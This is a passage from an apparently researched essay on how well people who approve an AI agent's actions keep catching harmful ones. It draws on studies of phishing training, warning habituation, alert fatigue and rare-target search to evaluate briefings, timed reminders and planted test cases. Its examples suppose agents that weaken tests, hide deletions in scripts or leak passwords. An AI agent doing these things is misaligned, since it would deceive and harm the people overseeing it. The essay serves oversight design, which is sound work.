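Spending 11 hours reading isn't worthwhile if the agent can only damage a build folder, which takes minutes to recreate. It probably is worthwhile if the agent can erase a company's payment records, even if only one action in 2,000 is harmful. The last row represents a tired monitor, who gains less from reading carefully. If careful reading late in a session catches little more than skimming does, telling people to read carefully is a poor use of their time even when the stakes are fairly high.

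One reason to distrust a monitor's judgement that checking isn't worthwhile is that experience is a poor guide to rare events. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day has about a 61% chance of getting through a five-day week without meeting a harmful one. A week without harmful actions therefore does little to distinguish a nearly safe agent from a perfectly safe one. Some harm also stays hidden, such as a leaked password that nobody uses until months later. Manzey and colleagues describe how skipping checks can become self-reinforcing. Each time someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping becomes more attractive, and with a reliable system nearly every skipped check ends that way.

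The second is that the person who saves the time may not be the one who bears the loss. The developer finishes an hour earlier, while the missing records harm the company and its customers. Skimming can then be reasonable for the developer even though it leaves everyone else worse off. Reminding people of their responsibility didn't change what Kupfer and colleagues' participants did, so it may not help here.

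The effort of checking also can't explain all the errors in these experiments. Skitka's students could verify a directive by glancing at another part of the screen, and Victor and colleagues' drivers were already looking at the object they hit. These students and drivers had heard that the system could fail, but they apparently did not expect it to be failing at that moment.

Where checking does take time, the harm is rarely spread evenly over the prompts. Suppose that 5% of them, such as those for deletions and changes outside the project, contain 80% of the harmful actions. Of 2,000 prompts, the developer would read 100 carefully, which would take 33 minutes, or about 42 minutes per harmful action. Reading the other 1,900 would take more than ten hours, or about 53 hours per harmful action. On these figures, a developer briefed on which prompts to read has far less to do than one told to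 verify everything, and so has less reason to abandon the briefing when busy. However, the developer would only skim the prompts that contain the other 20% of harmful actions.

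## How long security-awareness training lasts

Suppose the payment repair goes well, and the developer next uses the agent six weeks later, on another project, without being briefed again. No published experiment seems to have tested monitors of AI agents after a gap like that. The closest large body of evidence concerns phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link, opening a file or typing in a password. Like harmful agent actions, these emails are uncommon, look routine and reach people who are busy with something else. Many employers train staff to spot them, and researchers have measured how much of the benefit remains weeks or months later.

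### Studies that found a lasting benefit

Much of the early optimism came from PhishGuru, a training system from Carnegie Mellon University that sent people simulated phishing emails and gave a short lesson to anyone who clicked. In 2009, Kumaraguru and colleagues reported a trial in which 515 participants retained what they had learned after 28 days. A second lesson further reduced their risk of falling for phishing. The training did not make them less willing to click links in legitimate emails.

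The evidence from an earlier PhishGuru trial, at a Portuguese internet provider, is weaker. Slides from Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory (2009) report that people did better two days after training than before it, and still did about as well after seven days. But in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) point out that this trial had no true control group. If the later emails were easier to spot, people would have seemed to improve even if the training had no effect.

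Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, followed the benefit for longer. A German state surveying office gave its employees a compulsory tutorial of three to four hours, which covered phishing, passwords and general security. At each interval, the researchers asked a different group of volunteers to judge 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing:

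| Time of test | People tested | Sensitivity (d′) | Share of the initial gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months later | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months later | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months later | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months later | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

Immediately after the tutorial, people spotted 80% of the phishing emails, up from 62%. Their response criterion (how readily they judged any email to be phishing) did not change detectably, so they had become better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones.

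In the study by Reinheimer and colleagues, about half of the tutorial's benefit had probably gone by the fourth month, but the study can't show when the rest disappeared, or whether it did. Their conclusion that the effect had worn off after six months is too definite. They based it on scores from then on no longer being significantly better than before the tutorial, but with groups this small, the six-month result is compatible with anything from no remaining benefit to about three-quarters of the original gain. Employees tested after 12 months, with no reminder in between, did nearly as well as those tested after four.

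Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, found a significant benefit after five months. Their participants were paid student volunteers who took an online version of the course that lasted about 108 minutes. They judged the same screenshots each time, so familiarity may have helped them. Ho and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the gain is gone after four to five months, which is more pessimistic than the results.

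Six months after the tutorial, the surveying office also tried four kinds of reminder: a text, a video, two interactive example emails, and a shortened text. Immediately afterward, sensitivity ranged from 1.56 to 1.80 across the four reminders, compared with 1.45 for people who had no reminder. The shortened text, which took about three minutes and was the most like a briefing, had the lowest sensitivity of the four and was the only one that did not raise it significantly above the pre-tutorial level. The interactive examples made people more likely to call any email phishing, so part of their effect was greater suspicion.

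The reminders may have helped a little, but the study by Reinheimer and colleagues is poor evidence that they still did so six months later. The researchers recommend the video and the interactive examples because people who saw them still did significantly better at 12 months than the group tested before the tutorial. That difference includes any lasting effect of the tutorial itself, so the better comparison is with people who had the tutorial and no reminder. Among participants whom the researchers could match across both tests, the reminded groups scored 1.77 to 1.96, but they contained only 12 to 17 people each. With unmatched participants included, the reminded groups scored 1.54 to 1.73, and people without reminders scored 1.55 to 1.60.

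### Trials with real inboxes

Results look much worse when researchers measure how employees handle emails that arrive during the working day. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month trial at a company with more than 56,000 staff. The researchers sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for one, for instance by entering a password, and the other half saw no training. The page explained what had happened, pointed out the signs they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but employees could close it immediately.

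Employees in the training group clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times compared with 2,155). Their clicks amounted to about 6.1% of all emails sent, compared with about 5.2%. The difference is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because the trial was large and employees were randomly assigned.

One possible reason is that the page reassured people. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Someone who believes this has less reason to check, so the fourth premise fails. But only 151 of the 1,000 invited employees completed the survey, and not all of them remembered the page, so this explanation is tentative.

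Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system, over eight months in 2023. Employees there must take a security course every year, at times that depend on when they joined, so the researchers could compare people who had just finished the course with people who had finished it many months earlier. Both groups clicked on simulated phishing emails about equally often. If anything, the odds of clicking fell slightly as time passed, by 0.2% for each additional 30 days since the course, or about 2% over a year.

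This flat result could mean either that the course had no effect on clicking or that its effect lasted all year without weakening. The trial can't rule out the second explanation because it had no group that had never taken the course. The first is more plausible, since the tutorial at the surveying office lost about half its benefit in four months.

The hospital also tested lessons that appeared after a click. It randomly assigned employees to one of four versions or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page. The lessons were either static or interactive, and either general or about the email that had fooled the person. On average across ten different emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, or one fewer click for every 59 emails. The content of the email mattered far more:

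| Subject of the email | Control group clicked | Trained groups clicked (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The 1.7-point difference understates the lessons' effect on people who saw them, because only employees who clicked on an email got a lesson. The share who had clicked at least once rose fairly steadily, from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. So on average, only about 30% of the trained groups had seen a lesson before a given later email. If the whole difference came from those people, the lessons lowered their click rate by very roughly six points. That would be a useful reduction, but many of them would still click on the more persuasive emails.

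Most people hardly looked at the lesson. They closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the version, and more than half of all visits ended within ten seconds. People completed only 24% of the lessons. The rate was about the same for first lessons (23%) and later ones (24%), so it was not low because people had seen too many.

People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had received one without finishing it. They may have learned more, or they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who completed static lessons showed no such advantage. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since finishing an interactive lesson takes more effort and may select for more conscientious people.

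Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, graded the difficulty of their emails on the standard NIST Phish Scale and also found training ineffective. A follow-up by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that lessons worked equally well whether given immediately or after a delay, and that rewards did not help. According to Ho and colleagues, this follow-up found a small benefit from training, but employees who got only an email warning of consequences if they failed again did just as well. A brief reminder that the threat exists may therefore account for most of the lessons' benefit.

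### Why the two sets of results differ

The surveying office measured whether people could recognise a phishing email when asked to. Being asked reminded them of the training, and half of the emails were phishing. At the hospital, employees had to think of phishing unprompted while doing their jobs. The second of the four premises is that the monitor has the briefing in mind. A screenshot test ensures that this is true, while a simulated attack tests whether it is. People can therefore remember much of their training for months and still click on links in phishing emails.

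The participants differed too. About a fifth of the surveying office's staff took part in its tests, and they were volunteers. Ho and colleagues mention a laboratory study in which people spent 15 minutes on their training, while most hospital employees left the training page within seconds. People can't forget what they never learned, so the workplace trials are weak evidence about how fast training fades. They are stronger evidence that employees never take in much of it.

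Changes in the difficulty of the test emails can also distort results. If a company sent the vacation-policy email in January, trained everyone and then sent the password email in June, clicks might fall from about 31% to 2% even if the training taught nobody anything. Ho and colleagues suggest that such changes explain some of the more favourable earlier results from studies without control groups. Reinheimer and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same kind of test each time.

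The large workplace trials count clicks on phishing emails but not legitimate emails that people wrongly avoid, so they don't measure the false alarm rate. The warning of consequences in the 2024 follow-up may have worked partly by scaring employees away from links in general, and the click counts would not show this. The surveying office's tests and the PhishGuru research did check how people treated legitimate emails, and both found that people got better at telling them apart from phishing.

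### Does forgetting explain the loss?

If a benefit shrinks over months, people may be forgetting what they learned, but they could also be losing interest in protecting themselves. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in five experiments with 11,759 people. They studied "inoculation", in which people hear that someone may try to mislead them and see a weakened example of the trick. Some participants also got a booster session after eight or nine days.

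The table shows how much better inoculated people did than a control group, in standard deviations:

| Type of lesson | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six common tricks | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
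| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not tested in the booster experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

In little more than a week, the text lost about half of its effect and the game about two-thirds. The video had a smaller effect at first but kept most of it for a month. Maertens and colleagues think specific content is easier to remember and to recognise later, and they cite a meta-analysis in which lessons about particular content had larger effects than lessons about general techniques. This suggests that telling a monitor to watch for deletions and leaked secrets would work better than telling them to be careful, but the three lessons differed in too many other ways to show that specific content made the difference.

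Participants who remembered more of the lesson also resisted misinformation better, and Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the dominant factor. The booster results only partly support this conclusion. In the text experiment, people who read the lesson twice scored 0.74 standard deviations higher on a memory test than people who read it once, but their advantage in resisting the false claim was not statistically significant.

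The video experiment fits the memory explanation less well. It tested how three boosters affected people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. After 29 days, inoculated people who had no booster scored 0.34 points above the control group. Those who watched the original video again remembered more but scored only 0.36 points above the control group. A new video that went back over how to recognise manipulative language raised the advantage to 0.64, although it improved memory slightly less than the repeat did. Better memory therefore can't be the only reason the new video worked. People may have learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the first one.

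The third booster was a video that repeated the threat without explaining how to recognise it. People who saw it scored 0.38 points above the control group, little better than training without a booster. Maertens and colleagues treat this as further evidence that memory matters more than motivation. But the video did not detectably increase motivation, so the experiment could not show the effect of higher motivation.

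Testing may also help people retain a lesson. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment by Maertens and colleagues in which the benefit of a 15-minute game wore off after two months, but lasted for three when participants took repeated tests. The surveying office saw no clear benefit from repeated testing. Employees who took its test at both six and 12 months did about as well at 12 months as those who took it only then, though the groups were small.

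### From inboxes to agents

A person hired to watch an agent is more like someone judging screenshots than a nurse reading email, because their job is to look for harm and they must make a decision at each approval prompt. They should therefore recall their training more easily, and the hospital's results may be too pessimistic for them. The developer with the payment bug falls somewhere in between, since they have to answer the prompt but are focused mostly on the repair.

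In another respect, the email results are too reassuring, because ignoring a phishing email is usually safe, whereas approving a command without reading it lets any harm through. In Lain and colleagues' trial, employees neither clicked on nor reported about 85% of the simulated emails. Some may have recognised the fraud, while others may never have opened the email. The company did not record which, so a low click rate doesn't show that people recognised the other emails as fraudulent.

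An organisation can also manage with a few alert employees, because a phishing campaign usually reaches many people and one report can expose it. Lain and colleagues found that after a company put a report button in its email program, staff kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate for 15 months. Only 29% of participants ever reported one, but the researchers estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it. An agent's permission prompt normally reaches one person, so nobody else can catch a danger that person misses.

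The studies provide little evidence on how long the effects of a half-minute briefing last, since most of the lessons were longer. People may remember three red flags more easily than a three-hour tutorial, but a briefing gives them less practice and explanation. The six-month interval that Reinheimer and colleagues suggest would be a poor basis for scheduling briefings. The colleague could brief the developer again before each session, which would take half a minute and largely prevent forgetting between sessions. It would help less with lapses of attention late in a session.

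## Reminders, and why people stop noticing them

A briefing before each session may have worn off by prompt 140, but software could repeat it while the developer works. These reminders might bring detection late in the session back to its early level. However, a reminder can change how people behave without changing what they catch. In *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*, warnings made people respond more slowly to mobile payment requests, which suggests that they noticed the warnings, but a slower response can still be wrong. In Victor and colleagues' study, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some drivers still hit the obstacle.

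### How a warning becomes familiar

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. The usual definition, quoted in *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects*, excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. For example, people who no longer notice a ticking clock can still hear it.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. They automatically compare later warnings with this model and pay less attention when they match. Attention should therefore recover after a break, as the model fades, or when the warning looks different.

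People stop noticing warnings quickly. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes an earlier brain-imaging study by the same research group, in which activity in visual areas dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning. Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people for five days. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and rated the severity of 40 security warnings, each shown four times. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where the eyes pause, and the average fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

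Within a day, people made about 0.76 fewer fixations on the fourth showing of a warning than on the first. By the next day they had regained 0.37, or about half the loss. The researchers also varied the look of half the warnings by adding a symbol, a red background or an animation. This slowed the decline in fixations by about a third within a day and a fifth over the week, but did not improve overnight recovery.

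Someone who knows a warning well may need only a glance to respond correctly, so fewer fixations don't necessarily mean worse decisions. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured what people did.

### Four forbidden permissions

The second experiment is also one of the closest tests of whether a briefing lasts for weeks. Students had to download and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Their instructions named four permissions that no app should have: charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording sound at any time and selling their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these before starting. Before each download, a screen listed the app's permissions, and the student could accept or cancel.

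At first, students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose permission screen always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose screen kept changing refused 76%.

Forgetting probably doesn't explain much of the decline. At the end, students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They still recognised the forbidden ones as dangerous, though they might not have been able to list all four from memory.

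The students may instead have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted. Vance and colleagues answer that this was equally true of both groups, so it can't explain why one group refused more. That is a good argument about the 21-point gap, but refusals also fell by 11 points in the group with the changing screen, and either habituation or harmless experience could have caused that. The changing screen may also have made students more suspicious of everything, which we can't rule out because the paper doesn't report how often they refused safe apps.

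A break of at least a day roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next forbidden permission. This result is less certain than the paper suggests, because it is significant only on a one-sided test.

The developer's conditions are harder than the students'. Students saw about 71 permission screens in three weeks, and more than a third contained a forbidden permission. The developer sees 200 prompts in one session, and two are harmful. Even with the experiment's 16 designs, each would appear about 12 times. The experiment also varied the screen on which students made their decision, so the closest equivalent would be a permission prompt that changes its appearance rather than a separate reminder with varied wording.

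### When there are too many reminders

Hospitals and clinics have years of records on how busy professionals respond to repeated software reminders. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software issued drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. If that drop compounds, acceptance with four reminders is about a third of what it is with one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

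Ancker and colleagues also checked whether clinicians gradually stopped responding to newly introduced reminders, as habituation would predict. They found no such decline, and the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference either. Clinicians may have ignored repeated reminders because they had already dealt with them. The study can't establish that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, since patients who trigger many reminders also tend to have more complicated problems.

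Other evidence on alert volume is weaker. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of UK nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Some of this evidence is self-reported, and the nurses' wards may have differed in other ways.

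Frequent messages can also stop people from noticing a new one. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A follow-up found that showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third. A developer who has dismissed 100 permission prompts might dismiss a reminder that looks similar without reading it, even if the reminder is new.

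### Drivers who learn the timing

Partly automated cars remind drivers to pay attention, and drivers learn how these reminders work. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) observed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it. If the car detects no pressure on the steering wheel, it shows a message and a flashing light on the central screen. If the driver doesn't respond, the car beeps, and eventually it slows down and disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

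Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had apparently learned how long they could ignore the car before it beeped. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and on other activities, such as using a phone, each rose by 9 points.

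Mueller and colleagues find this partly encouraging, because drivers responded before the reminders escalated and long spells of inattention became rarer. They conclude that well-designed safeguards can teach safer behaviour. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more critical in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. He says that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do that.

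Both interpretations fit the reminder counts. Multiplying the number of reminders by their average length gives about 16 minutes of reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. By the fourth week, drivers had many short spells of reminders instead of a few long ones. Short spells are probably less dangerous, but the study did not measure whether drivers noticed hazards.

Other details support Harkey's view. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it, when it drew their eyes to the screen, and 74% just after it. In about half of the cases the researchers could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared. Drivers could also dismiss it by turning a scroll wheel or nudging the steering wheel with a knee. But the study had no group that drove without reminders, so we can't tell how inattentive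 these drivers would otherwise have been.

A second study from the same institutions shows that drivers can comply with reminders and still be distracted. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed three groups of drivers who used a similar system from Volvo. The last group's cars had redesigned reminders that became more urgent if the driver did not respond. While using the system, these drivers had both hands off the wheel no more than 2% of the time, but they were eating, using a phone or doing something similar about a third of the time.

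The two earlier groups, whose cars had simpler reminders, were distracted 6% and 7% of the time in the first fortnight and 19% and 25% in the second. We can't conclude from this comparison that the stronger reminders made things worse, because the last group drove more than twice as much as either of the others and its training emphasised the system's benefits. Reagan told IIHS that the team could not be sure the software changes explained the differences.

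A button marked "I have checked this" would be the developer's equivalent of nudging the wheel. The developer would soon press it out of habit when approving a command.

### What a reminder should say

The wording of a reminder matters. Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein (1998), in *Prospective memory*, gave people a long series of word puzzles and asked them to circle three words if they came up. In two experiments, some participants also saw three messages telling them to remember the three words. The messages made no detectable difference. Participants who saw them circled 60% of the words they found in the first experiment and 57% in the second, compared with 59% and 66% for those who didn't.

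The next experiment tried fuller reminders with 81 students:

| Content of the reminder | Target words circled |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 42% |
| Remember the three words | 28% |
| Remember the three words and what to do if you see them | 95% |
| The same, and imagine yourself doing it | 76% |

Students in every group could recall most of the words afterwards (86% in the group without reminders), so few had forgotten them. Guynn and colleagues conclude that a reminder must strengthen the link between the cue and the action, much like the if-then plans discussed earlier. On this evidence, "Remember the three red flags" may be useless, while "If the agent edits a test, read the change before approving" could help considerably.

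It made no detectable difference whether the reminder came one or six minutes before the word. But the groups were small, the sessions lasted about 45 minutes, and three reminders are too few for much habituation. Recognising a word is also easier than judging whether a test has become weaker.

### Why timing matters

A reminder of the right action that is always visible may not help people notice when to take it. Guynn and colleagues cite an experiment by Vortac, Edwards and Manning in which continuous cues did not improve performance. They suggest that people may have habituated to the cues.

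The clearest comparison of reminders is *Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation* (Loft, Smith and Bhaskara, 2011). Participants were asked to replace a routine action with a different one when they accepted certain aircraft. On-screen notes listed those aircraft and the required action. Notes that did not signal when an aircraft had arrived were no better than no notes. When the notes flashed as an aircraft needed accepting, participants made fewer errors and did their other work more efficiently.

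In *Minimizing the disruptive effects of prospective memory in simulated air traffic control* (Loft, Smith and Remington, 2013), notes appeared and flashed only when a relevant aircraft needed accepting. With 20 such aircraft in 40 minutes, the notes reduced errors by 11%. In a second experiment, only one such aircraft came, about 40 minutes after the instruction, and the notes reduced errors by 34%. The second result is more relevant to the developer, who also has to act on a rare event long after a briefing. The simulator could always identify the relevant aircraft, though, so every flash was correct.

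A well-timed reminder helps because people no longer have to keep looking out for the event. *Recent Reminders with Word-Image Information Can Improve Children's Prospective Memory Performance* argues this about reminders that come just before the event, and adds that they should help most when people have little attention to spare. A developer in the middle of debugging has little attention to spare.

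In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. They valued alerts that gave them information they might easily forget.

An hourly reminder is unlikely to arrive just when a monitor needs it. If each one fully restored attention for ten minutes, which is a guess, it would cover one-sixth of the session. In Anthropic's experiment, detection was 17% early on and 5% late. If monitors detected 17% during those ten minutes and 5% the rest of the time, the average would be 7%.

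### Four reminders for the payment repair

The developer's colleague could set up any of four reminders. Nobody seems to have compared them with people who monitor agents, so the evidence comes from other tasks:

| Reminder | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent banner listing the three red flags | Continuous cues did not help in the study Guynn and colleagues cite | It gives no sign of when to act, and people soon stop seeing it |
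| An hourly message | Guynn and colleagues' reminders helped greatly when they named both the cue and the action | It will usually come at the wrong time |
| A message that changes each time | Vance and colleagues' students refused more forbidden permissions when the screen varied | Refusals still fell, and the timing problem remains |
| A question when the agent edits a test file | Flashing notes reduced errors in simulated air traffic control | Software must recognise the edit |

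The banner may help a little. In Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents, people who saw constant reminders were more likely to suspect a problem than those who saw only a warning at the start. Alerts timed to suspicious output worked slightly better than constant reminders, but the groups were too small to show that the timing made the difference.

Varying the hourly message might be worthwhile if its content changes as well as its colour. One message could show a weakened test and the next a script that hides a deletion. In the misinformation experiments described earlier, a new booster video helped more than a repeat of the old one. But the developer would still have to remember the message when the relevant edit appeared.

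A question that appears only when the agent edits a test looks the most promising. It could read, "This edit changes a test. Would the test still fail if the payment bug came back?" This wording identifies the cue and what the developer should check. If the agent edits test files ten times in 200 prompts and weakens one test, the question is relevant to a real problem one time in ten. A question on every prompt, much like Skitka's indiscriminate "Verify" prompt, would be relevant to a weakened test one time in 200.

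The developer could still learn to answer "yes" automatically, as drivers learned to nudge the wheel. Asking the developer to name the check that would fail might make it harder to answer automatically, but it would take longer.

The greater limitation is that the software must detect the risky event before it can ask the question. Edits to test files are easy to detect from the file names, but the question would miss the same cases as an if-then plan about test files. It would not be triggered by a changed setting that stops the tests from running, or by a deletion buried in a script. Detecting a leaked password may require software that can judge the code itself, and that software could block the action or ask another classifier to examine it.

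Suppose the software recognises 80% of the ways an agent might weaken the tests, and the developer catches 60% of those when asked but only 5% of the rest. The developer would then catch 49% overall, which is far better than 5% but depends heavily on the software's coverage. If the software recognised only 30%, the developer would catch about 22% overall.

The missing 20% could also become harder to catch. In the life-support experiments, people who had learned to rely on an alarm often overlooked faults when it didn't sound. A developer who gets used to the question may assume that an edit that doesn't trigger it is safe. The briefing should therefore list the events that trigger the question and those the developer must still look for unaided.

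## Planted test cases, breaks and lighter review loads

A reminder doesn't change the work. The developer still has 200 prompts to answer, two of them harmful. An organisation could instead mix known test cases into the prompts so that harm seems less rare, schedule breaks, or send people fewer prompts.

### Why people miss rare targets

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The share of harmful actions in the developer's session is also 1%.

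Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. In 2013, Wolfe's group found it in newly trained airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results for radiologists and for drivers looking out for hazards. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how often expert mammographers missed the same cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a set of scans where it was common. They missed 30% in the clinic and 12% in the set, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study.

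The rarest kinds of target are the hardest to catch. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* uses data from millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport baggage and reports that players were very poor at detecting items that hardly ever appeared. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and the harm is split evenly among five kinds, each kind appears on average once in 500 actions.

People who seldom find anything give up a search sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Some also answer too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who missed a rare target had often seen it but pressed the wrong key, and could catch the mistake if allowed to correct their last answer. Van Wert and colleagues replied in 2009 that people still often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct their answers. Even so, holding each approved command for a few seconds,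 with an undo button, would be an easy safeguard to add. Making people wait before they answer looks less promising, since it did not help when Wolfe's group tried it in 2007.

A briefing can't easily stop people from adjusting to how rarely threats appear. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional screeners were told in advance how common prohibited items would be. The screeners still changed how readily they flagged bags between the first 20 minutes and the next 20, as they saw for themselves how often threats came up. If the colleague tells the developer to expect a harmful command every twenty prompts, seeing a hundred harmless ones will probably outweigh that warning.

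### Making harm seem less rare

In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together and adding other, more common targets. Only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That method added short bursts in which half of the images contained a target. After each answer in a burst, the image stayed on the screen with any target circled in red, and a message told people whether they had found it. In the rest of the task, targets were rare and people got no feedback.

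The bursts seem to work by changing what people expect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, explains that people used the images with feedback to estimate how common targets were, and remained more willing to report one after the burst ended. Developers are in a similar position because they don't find out whether most of their approvals were right.

False alarms also rose, which critics count against the method. In the developer's session, each extra percentage point of false alarms means about two more needless stops. Those stops may be worth accepting, because much of the loss over a long watch seems to come from growing reluctance to object, which a burst counteracts. But a burst would not make the developer any better at telling a dangerous script from a safe one.

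Becker and colleagues scattered the test cases through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. One version added 50 more displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback. In that version, students found more of the original targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A burst of 50 displays in the middle of the task worked about as well.

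In the next experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied which letter appeared in the planted displays. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. The benefit grew with the share of planted targets that matched the real one. Planted deletions would therefore probably not help the developer notice weakened tests, let alone a harm that nobody thought to plant. The planted cases would need to include every red flag in the briefing, in several forms.

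Becker and colleagues argue that plants improve sensitivity, because false alarms did not rise, but this is not decisive when false alarms are so rare. In a third experiment, with 32 people, plants raised detection from 68% to 76%. Under the simple bell-curve model, a greater readiness to object could produce that gain while raising a 1% false alarm rate only to about 1.8%, which is easy to miss in a small group. Eye tracking supports their claim better, because it shows that plants changed how people searched. People looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often, and the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

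The rate of planted test cases was also high, at 50 among 250 ordinary displays. The same rate would add 40 prompts to the developer's session, which few developers would put up with. With four planted cases per session, the benefit could be much smaller.

Telling developers which cases were planted may also weaken the effect. A final experiment suggested that plants help because they make targets seem more common, not simply because they come with feedback. The students in it were told only that a target had been present. A developer who reads "that was a test" after each plant could work out that real harm is as rare as ever. Lying would avoid this problem. In one experiment that the meta-analysis describes, people found more rare targets after researchers falsely told them that some of their correct "nothing there" answers had been misses. But an employer that did the same would lose its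 developers' trust once they found out.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases to the scans did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. But double reading is a demanding baseline, and the result doesn't show whether planted cases would help someone who works alone.

### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports already use planted cases on a large scale. Their software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of about 1–4% of passengers' bags. When the screener answers, the software reveals that the threat was fake. Airports do this partly to keep screeners alert and partly to measure how many threats they catch.

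Buser analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million fictional threats and 728 screeners. The airport also ran 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fictional threats also caught more of the real items, so detection of fictional threats is a useful measure of performance. The records don't prove that fictional threats improve performance, because no group of screeners worked without them.

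The records also support the worry that people learn to recognize planted items. Screeners caught about 80% of the real items but a higher share of the fictional ones, and their scores on the latter rose over the four years. Buser attributes the rise partly to familiarity with the images, and cites a study in which a third of such images looked unrealistic. Buser recommends replacing some of the fictional images regularly, for example 10% a year.

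Planted commands could be easier to recognize as tests than planted guns. If a planted command would delete a folder that the project doesn't contain, a developer who knows the project will spot the test without judging whether the command is dangerous. A good plant would use real file names and fit what the agent was doing. It would also have to be harmless, like Anthropic's, which changed only the text on the screen.

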